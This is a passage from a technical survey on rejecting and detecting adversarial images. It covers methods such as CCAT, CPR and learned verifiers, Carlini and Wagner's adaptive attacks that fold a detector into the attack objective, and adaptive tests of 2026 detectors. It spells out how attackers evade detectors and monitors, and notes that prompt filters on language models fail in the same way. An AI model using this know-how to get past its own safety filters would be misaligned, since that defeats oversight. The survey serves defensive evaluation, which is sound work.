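Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes λ fall quickly. With ten classes, a change one tenth the size of the budget lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 41%. At half the budget, the target is 10.1%, almost the same as for every other class. The hope is that the classifier's confidence will also stay low beyond the budget, since nothing in training should raise it again.

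On SVHN, CCAT reduced the three error rates above to 39%, 53% and 29%. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was slightly higher than that of adversarial training against the attack used in training (68% versus 63%) but much lower against the L2 attack (52% versus 98%). CCAT also lost less accuracy on clean images.

CCAT is difficult to evaluate because weak attacks make it look much more robust than it is. Stutz and colleagues ran 84 attack attempts per image on SVHN. The strongest single attempt produced an error of 24%, but taking the worst result for each image raised it to 39%. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues later used even stronger attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection was 28%, compared with 50% for ordinary adversarial training plus a confidence threshold. On SVHN the two were about equal.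 Chen and colleagues tested only L-infinity attacks, so CCAT's advantage against other kinds of change may be real.

### A separate function for rejecting

CCAT still rejects on confidence alone. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) instead trains a classifier f and a rejection function r together. In the basic version there are two classes, +1 and −1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the system rejects x if r(x) is zero or less. The penalties follow Chow's rule, with a penalty of c for a rejection. Training minimises the largest penalty an attacker can cause within the budget.

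These penalties jump from one value to another, which gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Kato and colleagues therefore replaced them with a smoother upper bound, known as the maximum hinge loss:

max( 1 + (α/2)(r(x) − y·f(x)), c(1 − β·r(x)), 0 )

The first term is large when r favours accepting an input that f misclassifies. The second term is large when r favours rejection. The constants α and β set how steeply each term rises.

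On a small benchmark called "australian", with c = 0.2 and an attack ten times larger than the one used in training, ATRO had an error of 13%, compared with 24% for adversarial training without rejection. A system with a reject option but no adversarial training had an error of 49% and rejected nothing. When the attack was ten times larger again, all the methods had an error of 55% and neither system with a reject option rejected anything, so an attacker can fool the rejection function as well as the classifier.

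The neural-network results are harder to interpret. In separating airplanes from the other CIFAR-10 classes, ATRO cut the error under an 8/255 attack from 33% to 17%. But the comparison system had no adversarial training, so the gain may have little to do with rejection. If the test set kept CIFAR-10's usual proportions, always answering "not an airplane" would have given an error of only 10%. In Pang and colleagues' tests with all ten classes, an extended ATRO was right on 36% of the attacked images it accepted, compared with 57% for adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold.

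Minimising the substitute loss is useful only if doing so also minimises the penalties it replaces, a property known as calibration. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) cites a proof by Bao and colleagues that no convex loss has this property for linear classifiers under attack. When two classes are about equally likely, a convex loss pushes outputs towards zero, where a tiny change flips the answer. The proof covers only classifiers without a reject option, but ATRO's loss is also convex, so it may not be calibrated either.

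### Confidence and rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues start from what they call the true confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Nobody knows this number when the system is in use.

True confidence is the probability a classifier gives to the correct label. When the classifier's ordinary confidence is above one half, its true confidence is above one half if its answer is right and below one half if it is wrong, whatever caused the mistake. Suppose the classifier gives its chosen label a probability of 70%. If that label is correct, the true confidence is also 70%. If it is wrong, the correct label can have at most the remaining 30%.

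To estimate the true confidence, Pang and colleagues add a small network that reads the classifier's features and produces a number A(x) between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

R(x) = confidence(x) · A(x)

The ideal A(x) is the true confidence divided by the ordinary confidence, and this ratio equals 1 when the answer is right. The correct labels are available during training, so the procedure can compute the true confidence of each attacked image. It adds a second loss that penalises any gap between R(x) and the true confidence.

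The separation survives some error in A(x). If A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the ordinary confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), then R(x) is above one half for right answers and below it for wrong ones. For ξ = 0.2, A(x) may be off by 0.1 and the confidence must exceed 55.6%. Take an input with a confidence of 60%:

- If the answer is right, A(x) is at least 0.9, so R(x) is at least 54%.
- If the answer is wrong, the true confidence is at most 40%. The error in A(x) can add up to 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 points, so R(x) is at most 46%.

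This condition is hard to guarantee because an attacker can try to push A(x) away from its ideal value, and nobody can compute ξ for a new input without knowing the correct label. Pang and colleagues estimate that, even without an attack, learning A(x) to within ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a classification task with 20 classes.

In practice the gain was small. Against an attack on the classifier alone, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, rectified confidence raised accuracy on the accepted images from 57.3% to 58.2%. Rejecting on the true confidence would have given about 89% in a similar test, so the learned estimate achieved very little of the possible gain. The method outperformed the alternatives in Pang and colleagues' own adaptive tests. Under Chen and colleagues' attacks, however, its robust accuracy with detection was 48.8%, slightly below the 50.0% for plain confidence.

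### Rejecting inputs whose label is easy to change

Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent-prediction rejection (CPR), puts the abstention into a decision rule. It needs an adversarially trained classifier but no further training:

1. Classify the input x and note the label.
2. Starting from x, take m small steps that each lower the probability of that label, without moving further from x than a fixed distance, the consistency radius.
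3. Classify the end point. If the label has changed, reject x. Otherwise return the original label.

CPR applies projected gradient descent, a method attackers also use, to every incoming image. An attack with a limited budget often only just pushes an image over the boundary between two classes, so a small further change can push it back. Feature squeezing also compares two answers, but it applies the same transformation to every image, whereas CPR looks for the change most likely to alter the classifier's answer for each image.

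For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used ten steps and a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), chosen so that CPR would reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. Their adaptive attack searched for images on which the classifier is confidently wrong both before and after the ten steps. At a budget of 8/255, CPR still raised robust accuracy with detection from 50% to 57%. CPR needs ten forward and backward passes through the network for each input, plus two passes to get the labels.

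### Results in 2026

Two methods from 2026 take up different parts of this work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, whose detection rates came up earlier, keeps the classifier fixed and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier begins as a copy of the classifier. For each training image, an attack then looks for an altered version that meets three aims: the classifier chooses a particular wrong label, the verifier loses the correct one, and the classifier's internal activity resembles its activity on genuine members of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give the altered image its original label by minimising

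(error on the clean image) + 1.5 · (error on the altered image) + 0.5 · (disagreement with the classifier on the clean image)

In use, the suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. Each label has its own threshold.

On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful L-infinity attacks got past the verifier. Four older kinds of detector each let through at least 98% when the attack targeted the detector's own score. The improvement came almost entirely from training against attacks aimed at the verifier. Without that training, the AUC fell from 82% to 1%. Imitating the wrong class's internal activity made the verifier more accurate on clean images but worse at detection. The verifier is close to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, and the system largely amounts to using it to reject predictions from a more accurate one.

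With an L2 budget of 3.0, 96% of successful attacks got past the verifier. This may be partly because the attacks used in training could reach an L2 distance of only 1.74. On STL-10, which has larger images, the same L2 budget is smaller relative to the training attack, and only 38% got past.

Sournac and colleagues instead changed what the classifier itself learns. In their method, EV-AT, the network produces an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. Dividing each α by their sum gives the average class probabilities, and the system rejects an input if these are spread too evenly. The training objective is

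L = L_EV + β · D(log α, log α_adv)

The first term rewards evidence for the correct class on clean images and penalises evidence for the others. The second measures how far an attack can move the logarithms of the parameters, and the attack used in training tries to maximise this distance. Without the second term, accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images fell from 72% to 20%.

On CIFAR-10, with the simplest image preparation, EV-AT correctly labelled 88.2% of clean images and 55.4% of those altered by AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. IKL-AT did slightly better on the attacked images, at 56.2%, but its uncertainty scores were worse at identifying its mistakes. With the error rate held at 5%, EV-AT could answer substantially more attacked images than three earlier methods, which could answer only 18% to 26%. But AutoAttack is designed to change the label and doesn't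 take the reject option into account, so these results don't show what happens when someone also attacks the uncertainty score.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher figure from combining rejection with transduction, which means learning from the unlabelled test inputs before answering them. The combined system reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best ordinary classifier had 66.6%. The comparison is uneven, because the combined system gets credit for rejecting an altered image and the ordinary classifier cannot reject. The combined system must also learn from each new set of inputs before answering, so it would not suit uses that need an immediate response.

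### What a rejection costs

Robust accuracy with detection gives full credit for rejecting an altered image, even if the alteration is too small to matter. It can therefore understate the harm of rejection. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to react properly, and a person may have to step in, even though the classifier could have read the sign correctly.

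They therefore assign each rejection a loss ℓ(r) that depends on r, the size of the change. Rejecting a clean image costs 1, and the cost never rises as the change gets larger. They use two versions:

- **Step loss:** ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise. Rejecting a change of up to a fraction α₀ of the budget is as bad as a mistake, and rejecting a larger one is free.
- **Ramp loss:** ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t. The cost falls gradually from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget, and t = 1 gives a straight line.

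The total robust loss measures the worst outcome an attacker can cause on each test image. It takes the highest loss over all changes within the budget, counting 1 for an accepted wrong answer, ℓ(r) for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, and then averages over the test images. With a step loss and α₀ = 0, a rejection adds to the loss only if the image is clean, and the total robust loss equals 1 minus the robust accuracy with detection.

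CCAT shows how much the choice matters. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. With free rejections its total robust loss is therefore 0.245. But for 99.3% of the test images, CCAT rejected some change no larger than 0.02. Under the straight-line ramp, each of these rejections costs at least

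1 − 0.02/0.4 = 0.95

so the total robust loss is at least 0.993 × 0.95, or 0.94. The maximum is 1, which is also the score of a system that rejects everything.

CCAT's training targets probably explain this. It was trained on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, and for a change of 0.02 the formula gives a target of only 55% for the correct class. The classifier therefore learned to give low confidence to images it could easily have labelled.

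The table compares the methods under free rejection (step loss, α₀ = 0) and under the ramp with t = 2. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between predictions on the clean and attacked versions of each image. The MNIST budget of 0.4 and the CIFAR-10 budget of 16/255 exceed the budgets used in training.

| Total robust loss (lower is better) | MNIST, 0.4: free | MNIST, 0.4: ramp | CIFAR-10, 8/255: free | CIFAR-10, 8/255: ramp | CIFAR-10, 16/255: free | CIFAR-10, 16/255: ramp |
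|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training + confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| TRADES + confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.245 | 0.955 | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| Rectified confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| Adversarial training + CPR | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| TRADES + CPR | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.781 | 0.787 |

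For every rejection loss that Chen and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, CPR reduced the total robust loss by at least 7.3% at the larger budget and at least 12.8% at the smaller one. These reductions are relative. The 7.3% is a fall from 0.849 to 0.787, and the attacker still succeeds on most images.

CPR did worse in one comparison, on MNIST at the training budget of 0.3. Under the ramp with t = 2, its loss was 0.130, while that of TRADES with a confidence threshold was 0.075. Small changes to MNIST digits are easy to classify correctly, and CPR tends to reject larger changes that the other system can still handle. In the same setting, an attacker could prevent TRADES with CPR from answering correctly on 99.6% of the digits, nearly always by causing a rejection rather than a mistake. The total robust loss gives little weight to these rejections if the changes are large, and the weight doesn't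 depend on how many other inputs are already waiting for a reviewer.

### When rejection helps

Chen and colleagues also proved when a reject option can reduce the total robust loss. They took a two-class classifier, rejected every input within a distance δε of the boundary between the classes, and compared this system with the original classifier, which always answers.

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and δ is one quarter, so the system rejects anything within 2/255 of the boundary. For clean images that the classifier labels correctly, the effect depends on how far they lie from the boundary:

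| Distance from the boundary | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6/255 | The attacker can cause a wrong answer | The attacker may still get a wrong answer accepted |
| 6/255 to 8/255 | The attacker can cause a wrong answer | The answer is correct for changes up to 4/255, and then correct or withheld |
| 8/255 to 10/255 | The answer is always correct | The attacker can cause a rejection, with a change of more than 6/255 |
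| More than 10/255 | The answer is always correct | The answer is always correct |

Only images between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary benefit. An attacker can push them over it by at most 2/255, which leaves them inside the rejected zone. Images between 8/255 and 10/255 away are worse off, because the original classifier would have answered correctly. Rejection helps if enough images lie in the first band and if rejecting a large change is penalized much less than a wrong answer. If every rejection were penalized as much as a mistake, the reject option could only do harm.

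The choice of δ involves the same trade-off. A wider zone catches attacks on images closer to the boundary, but it also leads to rejections after smaller changes, and clean images inside the zone never get an answer. The theorem assumes that the system knows each input's exact distance from the boundary. CPR only estimates it, and its ten steps can miss a boundary that is close by. (Whether detecting an attack is any easier than classifying correctly in spite of it is the subject of a theorem by Tramèr.)

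## Do detectors work against an attacker who knows about them?

Many of the detectors described so far catch nearly every attack by someone unaware of them, but most catch almost nothing when the attacker takes them into account. Against such attackers, one of the strongest designs of 2026 still accepts more than half of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Why a fixed attack tells so little

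A fixed attack is one the evaluator chooses without regard to the detector. It changes the image to produce a wrong label, but not to keep the detector's score low. The score may rise as a result, but another attack might produce the same wrong label without raising it. A high detection rate may therefore reflect properties of one attack rather than ones that adversarial inputs share.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found two clear cases of detectors that did worse against a stronger attack, even though the attack made no attempt to evade them. One was Metzen's detector, a small network attached to one of the classifier's layers, which caught 99% of inputs from two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried their own, stronger attack. The best version of the detector they managed to train caught 81% of these inputs and also rejected 28% of clean images.

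The other case was a detector by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of standard patterns, ranked by how much the images vary along them. Attacked handwritten digits contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the pictures. Each MNIST digit is centred in a frame, so the outermost pixels of a clean image are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had raised them slightly. On CIFAR-10, where the picture fills the frame, the difference disappeared. An attacker who knew about the detector could have avoided the difference on MNIST by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

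### Attacking the classifier and detector together

Carlini and Wagner's basic attack looks for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

The first term keeps the change to the original image x small. In the second, t is the wrong label the attacker wants and Z(x′)_i is the classifier's logit for class i. The value of ℓ falls as the logit for t rises relative to the others, but stops falling once t leads by κ, so the attack gains nothing from raising the classifier's confidence in t any further. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for a suitable value.

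To include a detector, the attacker can treat it as one more class. Suppose the detector produces a number Z_D(x) and rejects the image if the number is positive. Carlini and Wagner kept the classifier's logits and added a logit for an "adversarial" class:

G(x)_{adversarial} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z(x)_j

An altered panda image might have a logit of 9 for "gibbon" and 5 for "panda". If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class gets (1 + 0.5) × 9 = 13.5, the highest of the three, and the system rejects the image. If further small changes lower the detector's output to −0.2, the extra class gets (1 − 0.2) × 9 = 7.2, and the system labels the image "gibbon". Any image that the combined network labels "gibbon" has fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so an attacker can run the original attack unchanged on the combined network.

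The combined attack didn't always work at first. Reuben Feinman and colleagues built a detector that runs the classifier many times, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off (dropout), and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It caught 60% of the images from the combined attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector's score came from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no value of c suited the whole search. They instead looked for images that the classifier would mislabel in the same way across many random selections of switched-off neurons. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector catches most adaptive attacks.

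### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven papers against all three kinds of attacker, and defeated all ten. Five schemes made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and the remaining two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. Six did much worse than their designers believed even against an attacker who didn't know about them.

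A detector by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues is the clearest example of how much an attacker gains by knowing about the defense. They retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, which caught 98.5% of an unaware attacker's attempts on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner, who had full knowledge of the system, succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance between the original and altered images rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

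Another test used an attacker who knew the method but not the parameters. This attacker trained a copy of the system on one half of the training data, while the defender used the other half, and 98% of the images that fooled the copy also fooled the original. The average distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on a classifier without a detector, so keeping the detector's parameters secret offered almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, the design failed even against non-adaptive attacks, because catching 70% of them meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

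The table gives results for six of the ten schemes. The distances are averages, first for the unprotected classifier and then with the detector in place.

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attack | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% caught | Always succeeds | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 98% caught | Always succeeds | 2.05 → 2.31 |
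| Network attached to an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false positives | Succeeds | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density of clean examples nearby | MNIST | Attacks caught | Succeeds | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% caught | 98% succeed | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST | 80% lose the wrong label | Succeeds | No increase |

The density and dropout detectors had some effect on MNIST, where evading them required distances near 4, large enough for people to start noticing that something is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but they were still invisible. The density detector didn't work on CIFAR-10 at all. In 80% of cases, the attacked image lay in a denser region of clean examples than the original photograph, even though the attack wasn't designed to do this.

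Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective. This is unsurprising, since the second network has the same weakness as the first.

### Adaptive testing, and how it goes wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* led many researchers to test their defences against informed attackers, but the tests were often poor. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack must come after the designers have completely specified the defence, and any later change requires a new attack. The paper compares this final attack to test data, which gives a fair result only if the designer has stopped adjusting the system.

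Obfuscated gradients are a common reason for false confidence in a defence. Most attacks follow the gradient, the slope that shows which small change to the input would help most. A defence can make that slope useless, by adding randomness or rounding numbers, without removing the adversarial inputs. The attack then fails, so the defence appears to work. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews this history, seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 depended on this effect, and adaptive attacks broke them.

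Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences of many kinds, all from leading conferences. These were harder cases because their designers had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, but all thirteen failed. No single strategy would have broken every one, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to study each defence and tune the attack to it.

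A good result for a detector is difficult to interpret. Testing against a standard collection of attacks is not sufficient, and when a custom attack fails, the detector may be strong or the attack may be badly designed. The detector's builders usually design the custom attack themselves, and they have less reason than a real attacker to keep trying. A reported bypass rate is therefore best read as a minimum. Like image detectors, filters on language model prompts tend to catch known attacks far more reliably than attacks designed with the filter in mind.

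### A verifier trained against its own attackers

*Learning to Verify* (November 2026) is one of the more careful recent attempts to build a detector that works against an attacker who knows about it. It trains a second network, the verifier, to check a fixed classifier's answers, using images designed to fool both networks.

For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far started from images that the classifier labelled correctly, chose a wrong label for each in advance, and altered the images within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They kept 1,000 altered images that received the chosen label, 100 for each class, and checked that each stayed within the budget. Between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the attacks fooled the classifier, so failed attacks did not inflate the detector's results. They also attacked four older kinds of detector with the same budget, targeting each detector's own score. The activation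 detector in the table is a simple model that scores the classifier's internal activity. Each detector's threshold was set to reject about 5% of clean images.

| Detector | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Bypass rate, CIFAR-10 | Bypass rate, SVHN | Bypass rate, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Confidence | 2.7% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
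| Mahalanobis distance | 0.6% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activation detector | 3.0% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

#### Why the Mahalanobis score fails so badly

The Mahalanobis detector has an AUC of 0.6%, which means it scores the attacked image as less suspicious than the clean one in more than 99% of random pairs.

This happens because clean images aren't perfectly typical. Suppose a classifier computes 512 features, each of which varies independently around its class average according to a normal distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean image from that average is then about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Almost no clean image has a squared distance below 400, because it would have to be unusually close to average in many features at once. An attacker, however, can search directly for changes to an image that lower this distance. If the search brings it down to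 300, the altered image is closer to the average of the wrong class than genuine members of that class are.

A defender could also reject images that look too normal. This would catch nearly all of these attacks, but an attacker doesn't have to lower the score that far. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the density detector, they designed the penalty to vanish once an image scored as more normal than half of the training images. Past that point the penalty no longer pushed the score down, so the resulting images needn't stand out at either end of the scale. A detector with a two-sided threshold would need to be tested against a new adaptive attack before anyone relied on it.

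#### What makes the verifier better

The verifier loses its advantage if it isn't trained on attacks aimed at it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that removing this training raised the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%, which is as bad as the confidence score's. Using a second network, or checking whether two networks agree, barely helped by itself.

The paper's "signature-guided training" makes the training attacks imitate genuine members of the wrong class. This improves accuracy on clean images but weakens detection. Without it, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, and the AUC was higher on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

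Two L-infinity attacks not used in training had bypass rates of 57.1% and 57.5% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the attack used in training. This suggests that the verifier has learned more than the peculiarities of one algorithm. But all three attacks follow the gradient within the same perturbation budget, so a different kind of attack might still succeed more often.

Changing the distance measure had a much larger effect. The L2 attack got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 95% of the time on SVHN. At a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the verifier rejected only 2.7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, so an attacked image was less likely to be rejected than a clean one. The verifier was not useful against this attack, even though its AUC of 64.5% suggests modest usefulness.

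*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists known limits of adversarial training, including lower accuracy on clean inputs and robustness that doesn't carry over from one kind of change to another. The verifier has both problems. It labels 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks. Because the two networks are separate, the classifier keeps its accuracy, but the verifier's errors can still make the system reject clean images. The extra network adds little computation, and the whole system takes about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

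### Three other adaptive tests from 2026

Adaptive tests have been published for three more detectors from 2026. Their headline results look considerably better than the verifier's, but much of the difference comes from the tests themselves.

#### GeoDetect

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies several of the older distance-based scores to models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP. These models turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be close to the embedding of a suitable caption. GeoDetect compares a new picture's embedding with those of a random batch of clean pictures.

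A theorem supports the method. If clean embeddings lie within a distance α of some surface, and an attacked embedding lies more than 3α away from it, then the attacked embedding will, on average, be farther from a randomly chosen clean embedding than its clean original was. To justify the second assumption, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues model an attacker who moves the embedding as far as possible from the clean distribution. An adaptive attacker tries, at least in part, to keep the embedding close to that distribution, so the theorem gives no guarantee against such an attack.

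In their adaptive test, the attacker maximises

(damage to the model's output) − 0.1 · (GeoDetect's score)

The attacker and the detector compute the score with different batches of clean pictures. The table shows the AUC on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, for an attack on the picture alone. The first score is the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, and the second is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

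| Model | Neighbours, ordinary attack | Neighbours, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

In this setting, the neighbour score did no better than guessing on ALBEF and TCL, so Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of the detector as robust is hard to accept for that score. LID did better on most models, and its AUC on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, stayed above 80% throughout. But on Flickr30k its AUC dropped to 32% for one version of CLIP, so attacked pictures usually scored as more normal than clean ones.

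Some results also suggest that the attack was weaker than it could have been. In an attack on ALBEF's joint representation of picture and text, LID's AUC rose from 74% to 90% when the attacker tried to evade it. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so adapting should never make detection easier. Part of the rise may come from a change in batch size between the two tests. The fixed weight of 0.1 is another possible cause, since a weight that suits one model and score may be wrong for another. The researchers also tried an attack that alternates between the two aims, which needs no weight.

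#### USAD

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of recent inputs as a whole differs from a reference set of clean images, instead of judging each image separately. Grosse and colleagues tried this in 2017 with a general statistical test, but Carlini and Wagner found that the test failed to detect the attack even with a batch of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images.

USAD uses two more specific measures. One compares how widely the classifier's features spread within the batch and within the reference set. The other adds random noise to each image 200 times and compares how much the features change. To judge whether a difference is significant, the detector pools the two sets of images, splits them at random many times, and recomputes the measures for each split. It flags the batch if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. This guarantees a false-alarm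 rate of at most 5%, as long as clean inputs still resemble the reference set. On a newer collection of clean images of the same ten classes, each measure alone flagged 8% to 10% of batches.

Zhou and colleagues' detector caught essentially every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images altered by an ordinary attack with a budget of 4/255. They then let the attacker minimise the detector's measures while fooling the classifier. The detection rate using the spread measure alone fell from 100% to 19%, but the combined detector still caught 82% of batches of ten and practically all batches of twenty or more, a result they call strong robustness.

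A second adaptive test used Carlini and Wagner's method, which keeps the change to each image as small as it can. With batches of 50, the combined detector caught only 44.8% of these attacks, although the first adaptive attack had failed completely at that batch size. Working with batches still seems to help, because a recent detector that judges images one at a time caught none of the same kind of attack. But the second attack used fixed weights, whereas the original method searches for a good one, so a better-tuned attack could well lower the detection rate further.

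Both adaptive tests used batches in which every image was adversarial. In practice the attacker decides how many to send. Let η be the share of adversarial images in a batch of m, with n images in the reference set. Zhou and colleagues show that reliable detection requires roughly

N · η² · Δ² ≥ a constant, where N = nm / (n + m)

and Δ is the size of the difference that attacks make to the measure. Halving the share of adversarial images therefore quadruples the N that the detector needs. Larger batches provide only some of it. With 100 reference images, N is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100.

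The experiments agree. These are the shares of batches flagged under an ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255:

| Adversarial share of the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

When 2% of the images in a batch are adversarial, the detector flags the batch only slightly more often than it would a clean one. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting a concentrated attack than to stopping an occasional one, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a monitor to use alongside detectors that examine single images.

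#### GraphRectify

A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers usually stops working when the operator replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the part of the detector that relates the layers to each other and trains a small adapter for the new classifier. The transferred detector had an average AUC of 87.7% across three datasets, three pairs of classifiers and four adaptive attacks, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch.

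All four attacks maximise the classifier's error minus the detector's error, with equal, fixed weights on the two terms. The detector's error measures how far the detector is from calling the image clean. A single-step attack reduced the AUC to 83.6%, a 20-step attack to 87.4%, and a 100-step attack to 91.2%. This is strange, because a longer search should be at least as good for the attacker as a shorter one.

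The objective probably explains this. Three of the attacks, including these, measure the classifier's error by cross-entropy, which keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ stops at −κ, but with cross-entropy a long search can keep increasing the total this way even if the detector becomes more likely to flag the image. The search can then miss the images that best evade the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out that the attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%. This shows that the attacks fooled the classifier, but they may still have searched poorly for images that fool the detector.

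GraphRectify learns only from attacks on the classifier. When the same two researchers trained the verifier without attacks aimed at the verifier itself, its AUC under adaptive attack was 1%. The detectors differ, but it would be surprising if GraphRectify kept its 88% against an equally determined attacker. The researchers list stronger adaptive attacks and other kinds of change as future work.

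Of the four detectors, the verifier has the most credible test and the least impressive headline figure. This is probably not a coincidence.

### What a credible evaluation must contain

Carlini and Wagner's recommendations from 2017 still cover most of what an evaluation needs, and later work has added to them.

- **An attack on the detector's own score.** The evaluator should use a strong attack that takes many steps, tune it to the detector, and repeat the work whenever the detector changes. If the objective has weights, the evaluator should search for good ones.
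- **Several attacks, with the best result for each image.** *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this because an attacker needs only one success. If two attacks each get past the detector on 40 of 100 images, and the images are all different, the bypass rate is 80%, not 40%.
- **Proof that the attacks worked.** Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and a check that every altered image stayed within the budget. Otherwise a weak attack can pass for a strong detector.
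- **Checks on the attack itself.** An adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one, and more steps should do at least as well as fewer. If either fails, as with GeoDetect and GraphRectify, the attack needs more work before its results mean much.
- **Detection at a low false-positive rate.** Carlini and Wagner ask for the detection rate when the detector rejects 1% of clean inputs. An overall accuracy of 60% could describe a detector that catches many attacks without any false alarms, or one that rejects a large share of clean inputs. GraphRectify's reported accuracy of 71% has the same ambiguity.
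- **More than one dataset and more than one kind of change.** MNIST alone made several useless detectors look good, and L-infinity attacks alone would have hidden the verifier's main weakness.
- **Public code.** Other people can then attack the detector with more persistence than its designers. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors from the published descriptions, because the designers hadn't released the code even when asked.

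## Is it easier to detect an adversarial input than to classify it correctly?

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial inputs has only a limited advantage over classifying them correctly. Anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, while a robust classifier has to recover the right answer.

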